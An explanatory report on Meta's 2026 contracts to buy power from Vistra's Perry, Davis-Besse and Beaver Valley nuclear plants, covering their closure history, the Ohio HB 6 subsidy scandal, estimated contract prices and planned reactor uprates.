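# Meta's January 2026 contracts for power from Vistra's nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania

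## The three plants and the market they sell into

On 9 January 2026 Vistra, a power company based in Texas, announced 20-year contracts to sell nuclear power to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta is buying the current output of two plants in Ohio, Perry and Davis-Besse. It is also buying extra output Vistra plans to add by upgrading those two and a third plant, Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Vistra (2026) put the total at 2,609 megawatts and said the electricity would continue to supply the public grid.

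Supporters of contracts like these often say they add clean power, because the buyer's money keeps reactors open and pays for improvements. Critics often suspect that a rich customer is taking power other people were already using. To judge either view, one has to know how the plants earn their money and how close they came to shutting down, because a contract can only rescue a plant that was in danger of closing.

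### How a plant on this grid gets paid

Megawatts (MW) measure the power a plant is producing at a given moment. Megawatt-hours (MWh) measure the electricity it delivers over time, so a plant running at 1,000 MW for one hour delivers 1,000 MWh. No plant runs at full power all year, and reactors must stop every 18 to 24 months to refuel. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a period as a share of what it would have produced at full power. American reactors usually reach 90 percent or more.

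All three plants feed the grid of PJM Interconnection (PJM), which runs the grid and the wholesale power market in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Pennsylvania. Generators there sell two main products, energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity itself, sold by the MWh at prices that change through the day. Capacity is the ability to produce power when the grid needs it, and PJM buys it separately, by the MW, in auctions. FirstEnergy Solutions (2018), the plants' former owner, explained that generators must offer their capacity in these auctions unless they get an exemption, and that PJM designed the auctions to take place three years before the capacity is due.

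Some invented round numbers show how the two incomes fit together. Take a 1,000 MW plant with a capacity factor of 90 percent. A year has 8,760 hours, so the plant delivers

1,000 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 7,884,000 MWh.

At an average energy price of $30 per MWh, that output earns about $236.5 million. PJM quotes capacity prices in dollars per MW per day. At $100, and if PJM counts the full 1,000 MW (in practice it credits a plant with somewhat less), capacity brings in another 1,000 × $100 × 365 = $36.5 million, for a total income of $273 million. If shutting the plant would save its owner $280 million a year in fuel, wages and repairs, running it loses $7 million a year, and the owner has a reason to close it. A rise of one dollar in the energy price would bring in another $7.9 million a year, enough to make the plant worth running.

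PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, makes much the same calculation. According to S&P Global (2021), it considers a plant at risk of retirement if the owner cannot expect market revenue to cover the costs that closing would avoid. That revenue comes from energy, capacity and some smaller payments for services that keep the grid stable.

A regulated utility has a cushion here, since its customers pay for the reactor through rates that a state commission approves. Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley have no such cushion. They are merchant plants, which live on market revenue and have no regulated customers who must cover their costs. (Companies tend to prefer the word "competitive"; Vistra (2024) described its reactors as the second-largest competitive nuclear fleet in the country.)

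A merchant plant can avoid price swings by signing a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to sell its output on agreed terms. Besides energy and capacity, it can also sell attribute certificates. Each certificate records that one MWh came from a given kind of source, such as a reactor, and its owner can sell it separately from the electricity.

### Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley

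Perry, on Lake Erie about 40 miles northeast of Cleveland, has one reactor with a capacity of 1,268 MW. Davis-Besse, also on the lake and about 35 miles east of Toledo, has one reactor of 908 MW. Their combined capacity of 2,176 MW equals the amount of existing output in the Meta contracts. Beaver Valley, about 30 miles northwest of Pittsburgh, has two reactors totaling 1,872 MW. Vistra reports more than 600 full-time jobs at each of the Ohio plants and more than 750 at Beaver Valley.

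Davis-Besse began commercial operation in 1978 and Perry in 1987, according to World Nuclear News' *Deactivation notices rescinded for Ohio plants*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the first Beaver Valley unit in 1976 and the second in 1987, according to RadWaste Monitor. Perry is a boiling water reactor, in which steam from the reactor drives the turbine. Davis-Besse and both Beaver Valley units are pressurized water reactors, in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to make the steam.

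The plants' capacity figures vary slightly between documents, but the differences don't matter to their history. PJM's files on the closures, for example, list Perry at 1,247 MW and Davis-Besse at 896 MW.

### The closure notices of 2018

In 2018 all four reactors belonged to FirstEnergy Solutions, the merchant arm of FirstEnergy Corp., a utility in Akron, Ohio. On 28 March it notified PJM that it would close all four within about three and a half years, and on 31 March it filed for bankruptcy. In an April release, FirstEnergy Solutions (2018) said that without help from lawmakers or regulators "we cannot continue to operate the plants on their current uneconomic basis." The closures would have affected about 2,300 employees. The two Ohio plants made up 14 percent of their state's generating capacity, and Beaver Valley made up 7 percent of Pennsylvania's.

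The company said in the same release that it was seeking state and federal "policy solutions" as an alternative to closing the plants. So the notices were both a plan and a bargaining position, and people in Ohio have argued since then about which they mainly were.

PJM, which checks whether a closure would endanger the grid, concluded that the reactors could retire on schedule with some transmission upgrades (PJM, 2018). FirstEnergy Solutions complained that PJM had ignored the plants' carbon-free output and their contribution to a varied fuel supply, according to World Nuclear News' *FirstEnergy responds to PJM grid reliability findings*. In its *Generation Deactivation Reinstatement Notification* (2020), PJM estimated that the nuclear closures and a group of coal closures would together have required $414 million in upgrades.

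There is decent evidence that the owner was preparing to shut the plants down. In August 2018 it asked to exempt the nuclear plants from the capacity auctions, starting with the 2022–23 delivery year. Preparations went further at Davis-Besse, which was due to close first. In *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*, the NRC's project manager, Purnell (2019), listed five requests that the operator filed between October 2018 and April 2019. They included new staffing rules and a license for a plant with no fuel in its reactor, a reduced emergency plan, and a quality assurance plan for decommissioning.

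The company could withdraw all of this paperwork, and later did. Refueling is probably a better sign of whether it meant to close the plants. A reactor that misses its refueling soon has to stop, and FirstEnergy Solutions had warned that from the middle of 2019 it would have to choose between refueling and shutting down. When it reversed its decision to close the Ohio plants, FirstEnergy Solutions (2019) said it would "immediately resume preparation" for refueling Davis-Besse in spring 2020, so it had evidently let those preparations lapse.

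### The Ohio subsidy and its collapse

What changed the company's mind in Ohio was a state law, House Bill 6 (HB 6), which Governor Mike DeWine signed on 23 July 2019. The law set up a seven-year charge on electricity customers to pay the owner of Perry and Davis-Besse about $150 million a year. At a 90 percent capacity factor that comes to almost $9 for every MWh the two plants produce, a large sum beside the $30 energy price in the example above. Three days after the signing, on 26 July, FirstEnergy Solutions withdrew the closure notices for both plants. (PJM's timeline has the date as 29 July, the following Monday.)

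The payments were due to start in 2021, but the law had collapsed by then. In July 2020 federal authorities arrested Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House. Prosecutors later proved that he had led a conspiracy to take nearly $61 million in bribes to pass HB 6 and defend it against a repeal campaign. *Former Ohio House Speaker sentenced to 20 years in prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, outlines the case, including the $230 million penalty that FirstEnergy Corp. agreed to pay in 2021 for conspiring to bribe public officials. The US Supreme Court turned down Householder's appeal in April 2026, according to WOSU's *Supreme Court denies appeal of Larry Householder's conviction* (2026). ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an Ohio grand jury reindicted two former FirstEnergy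 executives whose first trial had ended without a verdict.

Ohio judges stopped the subsidy before customers had paid any of it. Nuclear News' *Judge halts Energy Harbor nuclear subsidies* (2020) describes an injunction against the payments, which were due to begin on 1 January 2021. Associated Press (2020) reported that the Ohio Supreme Court halted the customer charge a week later. On 31 March 2021, DeWine signed House Bill 128, which repealed the nuclear subsidy.

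Perry and Davis-Besse escaped closure on the promise of $150 million a year. They never got the money, but they kept running, and their owner did not announce a new closing date. The 2018 threat to close them may have been a bluff. A consumer advocate quoted in The Business Journal's *Owners of 2 Ohio Nuclear Plants May Decline Subsidies* asked whether the plants had really been going to close, and the size of the bribes gives some reason to distrust what FirstEnergy said about the plants' finances.

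But by the time it lost the subsidy, FirstEnergy Solutions had left bankruptcy with much less debt. It emerged in February 2020 as Energy Harbor, owned by its former creditors, and within months was buying back its own shares. Micah Derry of Americans for Prosperity Ohio, a group that had opposed HB 6, complained to Ideastream Public Media (2020) that the company "suddenly" had $300 million to spend on shareholders. Energy Harbor replied that the buyback had nothing to do with the subsidy.

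The subsidy had also become a liability. In December 2019 federal regulators ordered PJM to set a minimum price on capacity offers from plants with state subsidies. A plant whose minimum is above the auction price sells no capacity. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2020), which fought HB 6 in court, pointed out in a memo that Perry and Davis-Besse counted as subsidized under this rule even before they had received any money. By early 2021 Energy Harbor was considering refusing the subsidy. Todd Snitchler, who ran a trade group of rival generators, told S&P Global that the new owners had said they did not want it.

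Energy Harbor's credit rating still suffered when the subsidy was repealed. The rating agency S&P cut it two notches, from the lowest investment grade to BB, according to an article carried by CDFA, an association of development finance agencies. But S&P expected bondholders to recover everything they were owed if the company defaulted. The market monitor's report on 2020 listed no nuclear plant in PJM as at risk, but for Perry and Davis-Besse it gave the subsidy as the reason. The repeal came a few weeks later, so the report doesn't show whether those two plants were at risk without the subsidy.

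### Why Beaver Valley stayed open

HB 6 did not cover Beaver Valley, which is in Pennsylvania, and the plant's closure notices stayed in place almost eight months longer, until Energy Harbor withdrew them on 13 March 2020. Energy Harbor (2020) said its main reason was Governor Tom Wolf's plan for Pennsylvania to join the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a group of eastern states that makes power plants buy allowances for the carbon they emit. Coal and gas plants pass some of that cost on in their prices, and reactors receive the higher price without having to buy allowances. The company added that it "would need to revisit deactivation" if the plan fell through.

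The plan fell through. Lawsuits kept Pennsylvania from taking part, and in November 2025 the legislature withdrew the state as part of a budget deal, according to Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania to Leave RGGI as Part of an Overdue Budget Deal*. Beaver Valley kept running anyway, so all four reactors have stayed open without the policies their owner had credited with saving them.

| Reactor | Capacity | Closure announced | Planned closing date | Closure withdrawn |
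|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | 908 MW | 28 March 2018 | 31 May 2020 | 26 July 2019 |
| Perry | 1,268 MW | 28 March 2018 | 31 May 2021 | 26 July 2019 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | 939 MW | 28 March 2018 | 31 May 2021 | 13 March 2020 |
| Beaver Valley 2 | 933 MW | 28 March 2018 | 31 October 2021 | 13 March 2020 |

### Vistra buys the fleet

Vistra agreed to buy Energy Harbor on 6 March 2023 and closed the deal on 1 March 2024. American Nuclear Society's *Vistra to grow reactor fleet with purchase of Energy Harbor* valued the deal at $3.43 billion. Vistra got about 4,000 MW of nuclear capacity and about a million retail customers, so the price does not show what the reactors alone were worth to it. Vistra bought the reactors to run them, and at the closing its chief executive, Jim Burke, spoke of expanding the company's carbon-free generation.

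When Vistra announced the Meta contracts, its strategy chief, Stacey Doré, said that "as recently as 2020" the three plants had been "on a path to retirement." That was true of Beaver Valley until mid-March 2020. It is an exaggeration for Perry and Davis-Besse, the two plants whose existing output Meta is buying. Their owner had withdrawn the closure notices in July 2019, although the courts put the plants' subsidy in doubt at the end of 2020.

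### What Meta was looking for

Meta wants nuclear power for its data centers, especially those it is building for AI. On 3 December 2024 it announced a request for proposals from nuclear developers. Meta's *Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation* (2024) asked for 1 to 4 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity in the United States, with delivery from the early 2030s. The company wanted steady power for its data centers and the communities around them, and hoped that ordering several reactors of one kind would lower their cost. Meta said reactors cost more up front than wind or solar farms and take longer to develop, so a buyer has to get involved earlier. According to ESG Dive, a spokesperson said the projects would support Meta's data centers as a whole rather than particular sites.

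The Vistra contracts came out of that request but only partly match it, because about five sixths of the power comes from reactors that have been running for decades. On the same day, Meta announced agreements with two developers of new reactors, TerraPower (up to eight units) and Oklo (a 1,200 MW site in southern Ohio). World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* covers all three deals and reports Meta's statement that they will supply the grids its operations depend on, including the one serving Prometheus, its large AI computing site in New Albany, Ohio.

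Timing probably explains much of the old plants' appeal. Oklo hopes to have its first Ohio reactors running as early as 2030, and TerraPower could deliver its first two units for Meta in 2032. Perry and Davis-Besse are already on the same grid as New Albany, and Meta's purchases from Vistra begin in late 2026.

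## What Meta agreed to buy and what it may be paying

Vistra described the contracts to investors in a Form 8-K on the day it announced them. Listed American companies file this form with the Securities and Exchange Commission to report news between their quarterly and annual reports. Vistra's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the megawatts at each plant, a rough schedule and a forecast of how much the contracts will add to the company's cash flow, but it does not include the contracts themselves. Vistra filed it under the heading for news that every investor should get at the same time, rather than the heading for entering a material agreement.

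Neither company has disclosed the price, which matters to both claims about the contracts. If Meta is paying about the market price, Vistra gets steadier income but little reason to run its plants differently. A much higher price may change what Vistra builds or keeps open, and may also mean that Meta is outbidding other customers. Vistra's cash-flow forecast is detailed enough to roughly estimate how Meta's price compares with the market's.

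### Megawatts by plant

The 8-K lists Meta's purchase by plant and separates existing output from planned uprates, which increase the power a reactor is licensed and equipped to produce.

| Plant | Present capacity | Existing output sold to Meta | Uprate sold to Meta | Total sold to Meta | Uprate as share of present capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | 1,268 MW | 1,268 MW | 213 MW | 1,481 MW | 16.8% |
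| Davis-Besse | 908 MW | 908 MW | 80 MW | 988 MW | 8.8% |
| Beaver Valley | 1,872 MW | none | 140 MW | 140 MW | 7.5% |
| All three | 4,048 MW | 2,176 MW | 433 MW | 2,609 MW | 10.7% |

The 2,176 MW of existing generation in the sale comes entirely from Perry and Davis-Besse. Beaver Valley's existing 1,872 MW is not included, although a Vistra web page about the partnership mistakenly lists the plant among the sources.

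Vistra's executives have also kept offering Beaver Valley to other customers. On a call with analysts in February 2026, chief executive Jim Burke said the company could still sign contracts for up to 3.2 gigawatts at Beaver Valley and at Comanche Peak, its nuclear plant in Texas (Vistra, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The annual report that Vistra (2026) filed the same month lists Comanche Peak at 2,400 MW, and Amazon has already contracted for 1,200 MW of that. The remaining 1,200 MW and a possible uprate of about 200 MW would give Burke only 1,400 MW to offer at Comanche Peak. Adding all of Beaver Valley brings the total to 3,272 MW, close to the figure he gave.

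The web page has a second mistake, about how much power is new. The uprates make up 16.6 percent of the 2,609 MW that Meta is buying, and Vistra correctly wrote in its announcement that more than 15 percent of the contracted capacity would be new to PJM. The web page changes this to a 15 percent increase in generating capacity across the three plants. The actual increase would be 10.7 percent, because the plants' present capacity includes the 1,872 MW at Beaver Valley that Meta isn't buying.

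New power makes up 16.6 percent of Meta's purchase, and PJM already has the other 83.4 percent. The extra power will increase the plants' combined capacity by 10.7 percent, and nearly half of it would come from Perry.

### When the deliveries start

In the 8-K, Vistra expected to begin delivering part of the existing output in late 2026 and all of it by the end of 2027. Burke was more exact in February, giving December 2026 for Perry and December 2027 for Davis-Besse. World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* (2026) has the same dates. The uprates come much later. Burke expected Perry's in the fourth quarter of 2031 and one more each year after that, until the fourth is running in the last quarter of 2034. (There are four because Beaver Valley has two reactors.)

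On this schedule, Meta will buy only existing output for almost five years, so the contracts will add no new power to the grid during that time. Meta will get 1,268 MW from Perry through most of 2027, then 2,176 MW from the two Ohio plants until the first uprate comes online in late 2031.

Vistra does not appear to have started deliveries from Perry by early November 2026. In August it was still leaving the Meta contracts out of its financial forecasts, though it expected part of them to contribute in 2027, according to Vistra's *Earnings Release Highlights* (2026). Vistra added the Perry contract to its 2027 forecast on its early November earnings call, according to the summary in *Vistra Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Ryder, 2026). The summary mentions no deliveries by then, which is consistent with a December start.

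The start of deliveries will be hard to see from outside, because the Perry plant will send the same power into the same lines as before and only who pays Vistra for it will change. The first solid evidence that deliveries have begun will probably come with the results Vistra publishes in early 2027.

### Why the plants stay connected as before

Vistra is selling Meta power front-of-the-meter, which means the plants keep feeding the public grid and Meta draws its power from that grid. A data center in central Ohio gets electricity through its local utility's lines, and nobody can trace that electricity to a particular reactor. The contract sets who pays for the plants' output and on what terms, while PJM continues to run the grid.

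The alternative is co-location, in which a large user sits beside a power plant and takes power from it directly. Vistra has agreed to this with Amazon at Comanche Peak, where Amazon will build on Vistra's property and use 1,200 MW. Amazon also plans to bring an equal amount of backup generation. Burke expects the site to receive its first power in late 2027 and the full amount by late 2032.

Co-location can get a data center running sooner, since it may need less from the surrounding grid, but in PJM it has been slow and contested. Amazon planned to place up to 960 MW of data centers beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Talen Energy owns most of the plant. Utility Dive reported in June 2025 that federal and state officials had objected, and that the two companies had switched to a front-of-the-meter contract for up to 1,920 MW. Talen said the new contract did not need approval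 from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets.

FERC ruled in December 2025 that PJM had to rewrite its rules for large users that co-locate with power plants. PJM was still working on them in February, when a Wells Fargo analyst asked Vistra whether the changes could add to Meta's costs. Stacey Doré, Vistra's strategy chief, didn't think so and compared the contracts to an ordinary front-of-the-meter sale. "It's not tied to colocation or to any particular load," Doré said of the deal.

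"Load" here means a user of electricity, such as a data center. The remark seems slightly at odds with the news coverage, which often linked the contracts to one site. *Meta Signs Multi-Gigawatt Nuclear Deals for AI Data Centers*, a Bloomberg story carried by Energy Connects, reported that Meta's nuclear deals would help power Prometheus, the AI computing site in New Albany. The two accounts are compatible if "help power" means only that Prometheus and the Ohio reactors use the same grid. But Prometheus can get electricity when Perry isn't running, and Meta's purchases, as Doré describes them, don't depend on Prometheus opening on time.

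Doré's remark also limits what the contracts show about new demand. Vistra didn't tie them to a particular data center, so the contracted megawatts don't measure how much extra electricity Meta will use in PJM. If Vistra had tied them to one, one could ask whether that data center would have been built without them.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Meta declined to give Bloomberg any financial terms. Vistra's filing omits the price per MWh and whether it rises with inflation, which makes a large difference over 20 years.

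The method of settlement is missing too. Two arrangements are common in such contracts. In a physical sale, the owner delivers electricity to the buyer's account on the grid and the buyer pays the agreed price. In a virtual, or financial, contract, the owner sells its electricity into the market as usual, and one side pays the other the difference between the market price and the agreed one. For example, if the agreed price is $80 per MWh, the owner ends up with $80 whether the market price is $50 and the buyer pays the owner $30, or the market price is $95 and the owner pays the buyer $15.

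The 8-K describes Vistra as supplying "energy and capacity," which sounds more like a physical sale, although a financial contract can also cover both. Power prices in PJM differ by location when lines are congested, and who bears the difference between the price at Perry and the price where Meta uses electricity depends on the contract's details. Perry and Davis-Besse also shut down to refuel every 24 months. Vistra has not said whether Meta gets less power in those weeks or Vistra has to make up the shortfall from elsewhere.

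Vistra reported in February that it had taken part in PJM's capacity auctions through the delivery year that ends on 31 May 2028, so it has probably already sold PJM Perry's capacity for the first year and a half of the Meta contract. If so, the simplest solution would be for Vistra to credit Meta with the auction payments, but neither company has described how the contract handles this.

The filing also does not specify who receives the attribute certificates. Vistra calls the power carbon-free, which is true of the reactors no matter who holds the certificates. By contrast, Constellation Energy, which owns the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, stated that Meta was buying the clean-energy attributes under its earlier contract for that plant.

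The most important unknown may be what happens if the uprates run late or fail. In the 8-K's list of risks, Vistra says that completing them on the agreed terms and schedule is subject to "various conditions, milestones, and termination rights in certain circumstances." It doesn't say what the milestones are, which side can terminate, or whether Meta could drop only the uprates or also the existing output. On the February call, Vistra's finance chief, Kris Moldovan, referred to a "second contract" that starts contributing in late 2027, so Perry and Davis-Besse seem to have separate agreements. That makes it more plausible that one part could end while another continues, but it is weak evidence about the actual terms.

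Vistra's later accounts don't supply the missing details. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Vistra (2026) listed $7.5 billion of fixed capacity revenue still to come, including $215 million in each of 2029 and 2030 and $3.3 billion after that. The PJM auctions Vistra had taken part in didn't cover those later years, so the revenue presumably comes mostly from long-term customer contracts, which may well include Meta's. But Vistra gives one total for all its customers and auctions, and describes the customer amounts as guaranteed minimums, so readers can't work out Meta's share.

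### Estimating the value from Vistra's forecasts

Vistra did publish how much it expects the contracts to add to its adjusted free cash flow before growth. This is roughly the cash its operations bring in after the cost of maintaining its plants, but before spending on expansion. Once all the deliveries are under way, Vistra expects the existing output to raise this figure by about 8 to 10 percent and the uprates to raise it by another 5 to 7 percent, measured against its guidance for 2026.

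That guidance was $3,925 million to $4,725 million, with a midpoint of $4,325 million (Vistra, 2026). Eight percent of the midpoint is $346 million a year, and 10 percent is about $433 million. For the uprates, 5 to 7 percent is $216 million to $303 million.

To get closer to a price, one has to turn cash flow back into earnings. Vistra expects about 80 percent of the contracts' extra EBITDA to become free cash flow. (EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, a common measure of what a business makes from its operations.) Dividing the cash flow by 0.8 therefore gives the extra EBITDA. For the low end of the existing output:

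$346 million ÷ 0.8 = about $433 million a year.

The last step is to divide by the electricity delivered. At a capacity factor of 92 percent, the two Ohio plants' present capacity produces

2,176 × 8,760 × 0.92 = about 17.54 million MWh a year,

and $433 million spread over that output is about $25 per MWh.

| | Existing output | Uprates |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2,176 MW | 433 MW |
| Output a year | 17.54 million MWh | 3.49 million MWh |
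| Extra free cash flow a year | $346–433 million | $216–303 million |
| Extra EBITDA a year | $433–541 million | $270–378 million |
| Extra EBITDA per MWh | $25–31 | $77–108 |

The $25 to $31 is a premium over the market price for energy and capacity. Perry and Davis-Besse would presumably have sold their existing output to someone else, so Vistra gains only the difference between Meta's payments and what it would have earned otherwise. The $77 to $108 for the uprates should be close to a full price. Without the uprates there would be no extra output to sell, so all of Meta's payment for it counts as a gain, less fuel and other running costs. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that Meta is paying three times as much for power from the uprates.

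Both results could come from Meta paying the same price for every MWh. In that case, subtracting the premium from the uprate figure would give roughly what the existing output would have earned without the contract. The low ends give $52 per MWh and the high ends $77, or slightly more after allowing for the uprates' running costs. Those are plausible market revenues for a reactor in PJM, so Vistra's forecasts would fit either a uniform price of around $80 to $100 per MWh or separate prices.

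### How far to trust the estimate

The capacity factor matters least. Using 90 percent instead of 92 changes the premium by less than a dollar. Vistra has since narrowed its 2026 guidance to a range of $4.3 billion to $4.7 billion. Using that range would raise every result by only about 4 percent, and the January forecast referred to the older one.

The 80 percent conversion is a bigger worry, because Vistra gives it as a weighted average for the existing output and the uprates together. Burke said the sale of existing output would not require any additional spending, so more than 80 percent of those earnings may turn into cash. In the extreme case where all of them do, the premium on existing output drops to about $20 to $25 per MWh. The uprates would then have to convert earnings to cash at a much lower rate to keep the average at 80 percent, and their figure would rise to between $102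 and $139. The calculation is therefore more reliable for the total value of the contracts than for the split between old and new output.

The $25 to $31 premium assumes that Vistra's 8 to 10 percent gain is over what the plants would have earned in the market during the same years. That is the natural reading of the 8-K, but Vistra measures the gain against 2026 guidance and didn't publish the power prices it assumed for later years. If it counted the gain from the plants' 2026 earnings, part of it could come from rising market prices, which would have benefited Vistra without Meta. The true premium would then be smaller.

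Inflation affects the uprates most because their full delivery isn't due until the end of 2034. Vistra doesn't say whether its forecast is in today's dollars. At 2 percent annual inflation, $100 in 2034 would buy about what $85 buys in 2026.

Moldovan's comments on the February call allow a rough check of these figures. He estimated that the Meta contracts and the purchase of Cogentrix, a company with ten gas-fired plants, would together add $700 million to $750 million in 2027. Only Perry would be delivering to Meta for the full year. Perry has 58 percent of the existing output in the contracts, so on the figures above it should bring in $252 million to $315 million. That leaves around $385 million to $500 million for Cogentrix, which is plausible given that Vistra paid about $4 billion net for the company.

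This is a weak test, though, because a different split is also plausible. If the gas plants earned $550 million, Perry's share would be only $150 million to $200 million, and the premium would fall to $15 to $20 per MWh.

Vistra's November forecast doesn't settle the matter. It includes both Cogentrix and the Perry contract, and its midpoint for 2027 EBITDA is $8.1 billion, up from $7.6 billion in the outlook that excluded them. The $500 million increase is well short of Moldovan's estimate. Burke said on the November call that expected power prices had fallen in Texas, where Vistra has many plants. This may explain the gap. Vistra did not publish a separate figure for Perry.

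### Analysts' estimates and Constellation's contracts

The most widely quoted price for Meta's nuclear power is "at least $100" per MWh, from a research note by the investment bank Jefferies. Energy Connects reports that this estimate combines all three deals Meta announced that day, including those with Oklo and TerraPower for reactors that haven't been built yet, so it isn't an estimate of what Meta pays Vistra.

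The same article quotes Rob Barnett of Bloomberg Intelligence, who thought nuclear power could cost Meta $141 to $220 per MWh, compared with about $50 to $60 for gas, wind or solar. The figure follows a discussion of the cost of building new reactors, and it makes sense only for them. Perry and Davis-Besse have been running for decades, and Vistra doesn't have to recover construction costs like those from their existing output.

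New reactors account for most of the power in the three deals, counting those on which Meta has only secured rights. Oklo's site and TerraPower's eight possible units total 3,990 MW, compared with Vistra's 2,609 MW. If power from the new reactors cost $141 per MWh and Vistra charged $80, the average weighted by megawatts would be about $117. So Jefferies can be right about the combined price even if Vistra's price is well below $100.

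Constellation's contracts are a better comparison because they also involve existing reactors. In June 2025 Meta agreed to a 20-year contract for the 1,092 MW Clinton plant, starting in June 2027. Jefferies estimated the price at about $70 per MWh, around $20 more than the plant could expect from energy and capacity sales in Illinois from 2028. Constellation did not disclose the actual price. Utility Dive reports that Constellation had given investors a range of $80 to $88 per MWh for future front-of-the-meter contracts.

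The estimated premium for Perry and Davis-Besse is $25 to $31 per MWh, somewhat higher than Clinton's $20. If the Ohio plants would otherwise have earned $50 per MWh, about what Jefferies implied for Clinton, Meta is paying Vistra $75 to $81. If they would have earned $60, it is paying $85 to $91. Either result would be in or near the range Constellation was quoting, so Vistra seems to have got a good price for its existing output but not an extraordinary one. The uncertainty about cash conversion could also account for the whole difference between Clinton's $20 and the $25 low estimate for the Ohio plants.

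Jefferies and the consultancy ClearView Energy Partners pointed to two reasons for Clinton's power to be cheaper. Meta is not physically taking power from the plant, and the plant's planned uprate is only 30 MW, which requires less engineering. Vistra has promised Meta 433 MW of uprates and could have recovered some of their cost by charging more for the existing output, but the contracts are private, so this can't be checked.

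The closest comparison for the uprates may be Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where Constellation plans to restart a retired 835 MW reactor (not the one damaged in the 1979 accident) and Microsoft has agreed to buy all its output for 20 years. As with Vistra's uprates, the owner has to spend heavily before it has anything to sell. Morgan Stanley valued the Microsoft contract at $98 per MWh, and Jefferies thought it could be worth as much as $115. The estimate of $77 to $108 for the uprates overlaps with those figures, but Microsoft's power should arrive years earlier, so inflation could account for some of the similarity.

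## How the plants are to produce 433 MW more

Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley already run at full power for most of the year, so Vistra has to raise their maximum output to get another 433 MW. When the NRC licenses a reactor, it limits the heat the core may produce, because many of the plant's safety analyses depend on that figure. An uprate raises the limit, and the owner then equips the plant to turn the extra heat into electricity. American owners have uprated reactors since the 1970s, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*.

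Engineers measure a reactor's heat in megawatts thermal (MWt) and the plant's electricity in megawatts (MW). About a third of the heat becomes electricity, and the plant releases the rest through its cooling system.

A plant can also produce more electricity by running at full power for more hours, which raises its capacity factor. If Perry's capacity factor rose from 90 to 92 percent, the plant would deliver about 222,000 MWh more a year. The 213 MW uprate planned there would add about 1.72 million MWh a year at a capacity factor of 92 percent, almost eight times as much. American reactors also have little left to gain from running more hours. Their average capacity factor has climbed from about 60 percent in the late 1980s to about 93 percent, according to *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities* (Fidlow, 2026), a study by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy for Idaho National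 Laboratory.

An uprate uses an existing reactor, workforce and power lines, but adds less power than a restart or a new reactor. A restart brings back a reactor that its owner had retired, as Constellation plans to do at Three Mile Island. New reactors like those Oklo and TerraPower want to build for Meta need their own licenses and construction projects.

Owners can also get more electricity from the same heat, for instance by fitting better turbine blades. This doesn't raise the heat limit, so it doesn't need the NRC's permission for a higher power level. Vistra's 433 MW appears to come from both methods, but mostly from extra heat.

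### The regulator's three classes

The NRC sorts uprates into three classes, mainly by size. The smallest, called measurement uncertainty recapture uprates, raise the limit by less than 2 percent and need little more than a better meter. Plant staff calculate the core's heat from the flow of feedwater, the water that returns to be boiled, and flow meters are slightly inaccurate. An NRC rule therefore required analysts to assume that a reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power. With a system accurate to 0.4 percent, an owner can raise the limit by 1.6 percent without exceeding the 102 percent the analysts had already examined.

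Davis-Besse received a 1.6 percent uprate in 2008, according to *Approved Power Uprates (1977-2021)*, a table from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Fidlow estimates that such projects take two to three years and cost about $1,400 per kilowatt of new capacity.

Stretch uprates raise a reactor's power by between 2 and 7 percent, using the margin between its licensed power and the higher level its designer analyzed. The NRC says they mostly involve changing instrument settings, without major work on the plant, but Fidlow writes that they often require significant modifications. The study estimates that they take five to seven years and cost more than $3,000 per kilowatt.

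Anything larger is an extended uprate, and the NRC has approved increases of up to 20 percent. Fidlow expects these to take about as long as stretch uprates and to cost about as much per kilowatt, but they change far more of the plant:

- The core has to produce more heat in the same space. Owners usually load slightly more enriched uranium or replace a larger share of the fuel at each refueling.
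- The extra heat boils more water, so more steam and water rush through the pipes, valves and pumps. Some of these need replacing.
- The high-pressure turbine, which receives the steam first, usually needs new blades or other internal parts to handle the flow.
- The generator often needs new windings, and the transformer that connects it to the grid may be too small for the extra power.
- The owner has to repeat the accident analyses at the higher power and show that the plant would remain safe. A small containment building or limited cooling water can restrict the size of the uprate.

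### Where Vistra's uprates fit

The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates*, last updated in March 2026, lists all four of Vistra's planned uprates as extended. Perry's is by far the largest, at 16.8 percent of current electrical output, compared with 8.8 percent at Davis-Besse and 7.5 percent at Beaver Valley.

The heat figures give a better idea of how hard Vistra will push each reactor. The table combines the planned increases listed by the NRC with earlier ones recorded by the Nuclear Energy Institute, and shows each heat limit as a percentage of the reactor's original limit.

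| Reactor | Earlier uprates | Heat limit now | Planned increase | Heat limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | 5% (2000) | 105% | 598 MWt | 122% |
| Davis-Besse | 1.6% (2008) | 102% | 197 MWt | 109% |
| Beaver Valley 1 | 1.4% (2001), 8% (2006) | 109% | 200 MWt | 117% |
| Beaver Valley 2 | 1.4% (2001), 8% (2006) | 109% | about 200 MWt | 117% |

The number for Beaver Valley 2 is an inference, because the NRC gives only a total for the four applications that owners plan for 2030. An earlier version of the NRC's list had three applications for that year and a total 200 MWt lower, so the extra 200 MWt is probably from Beaver Valley 2.

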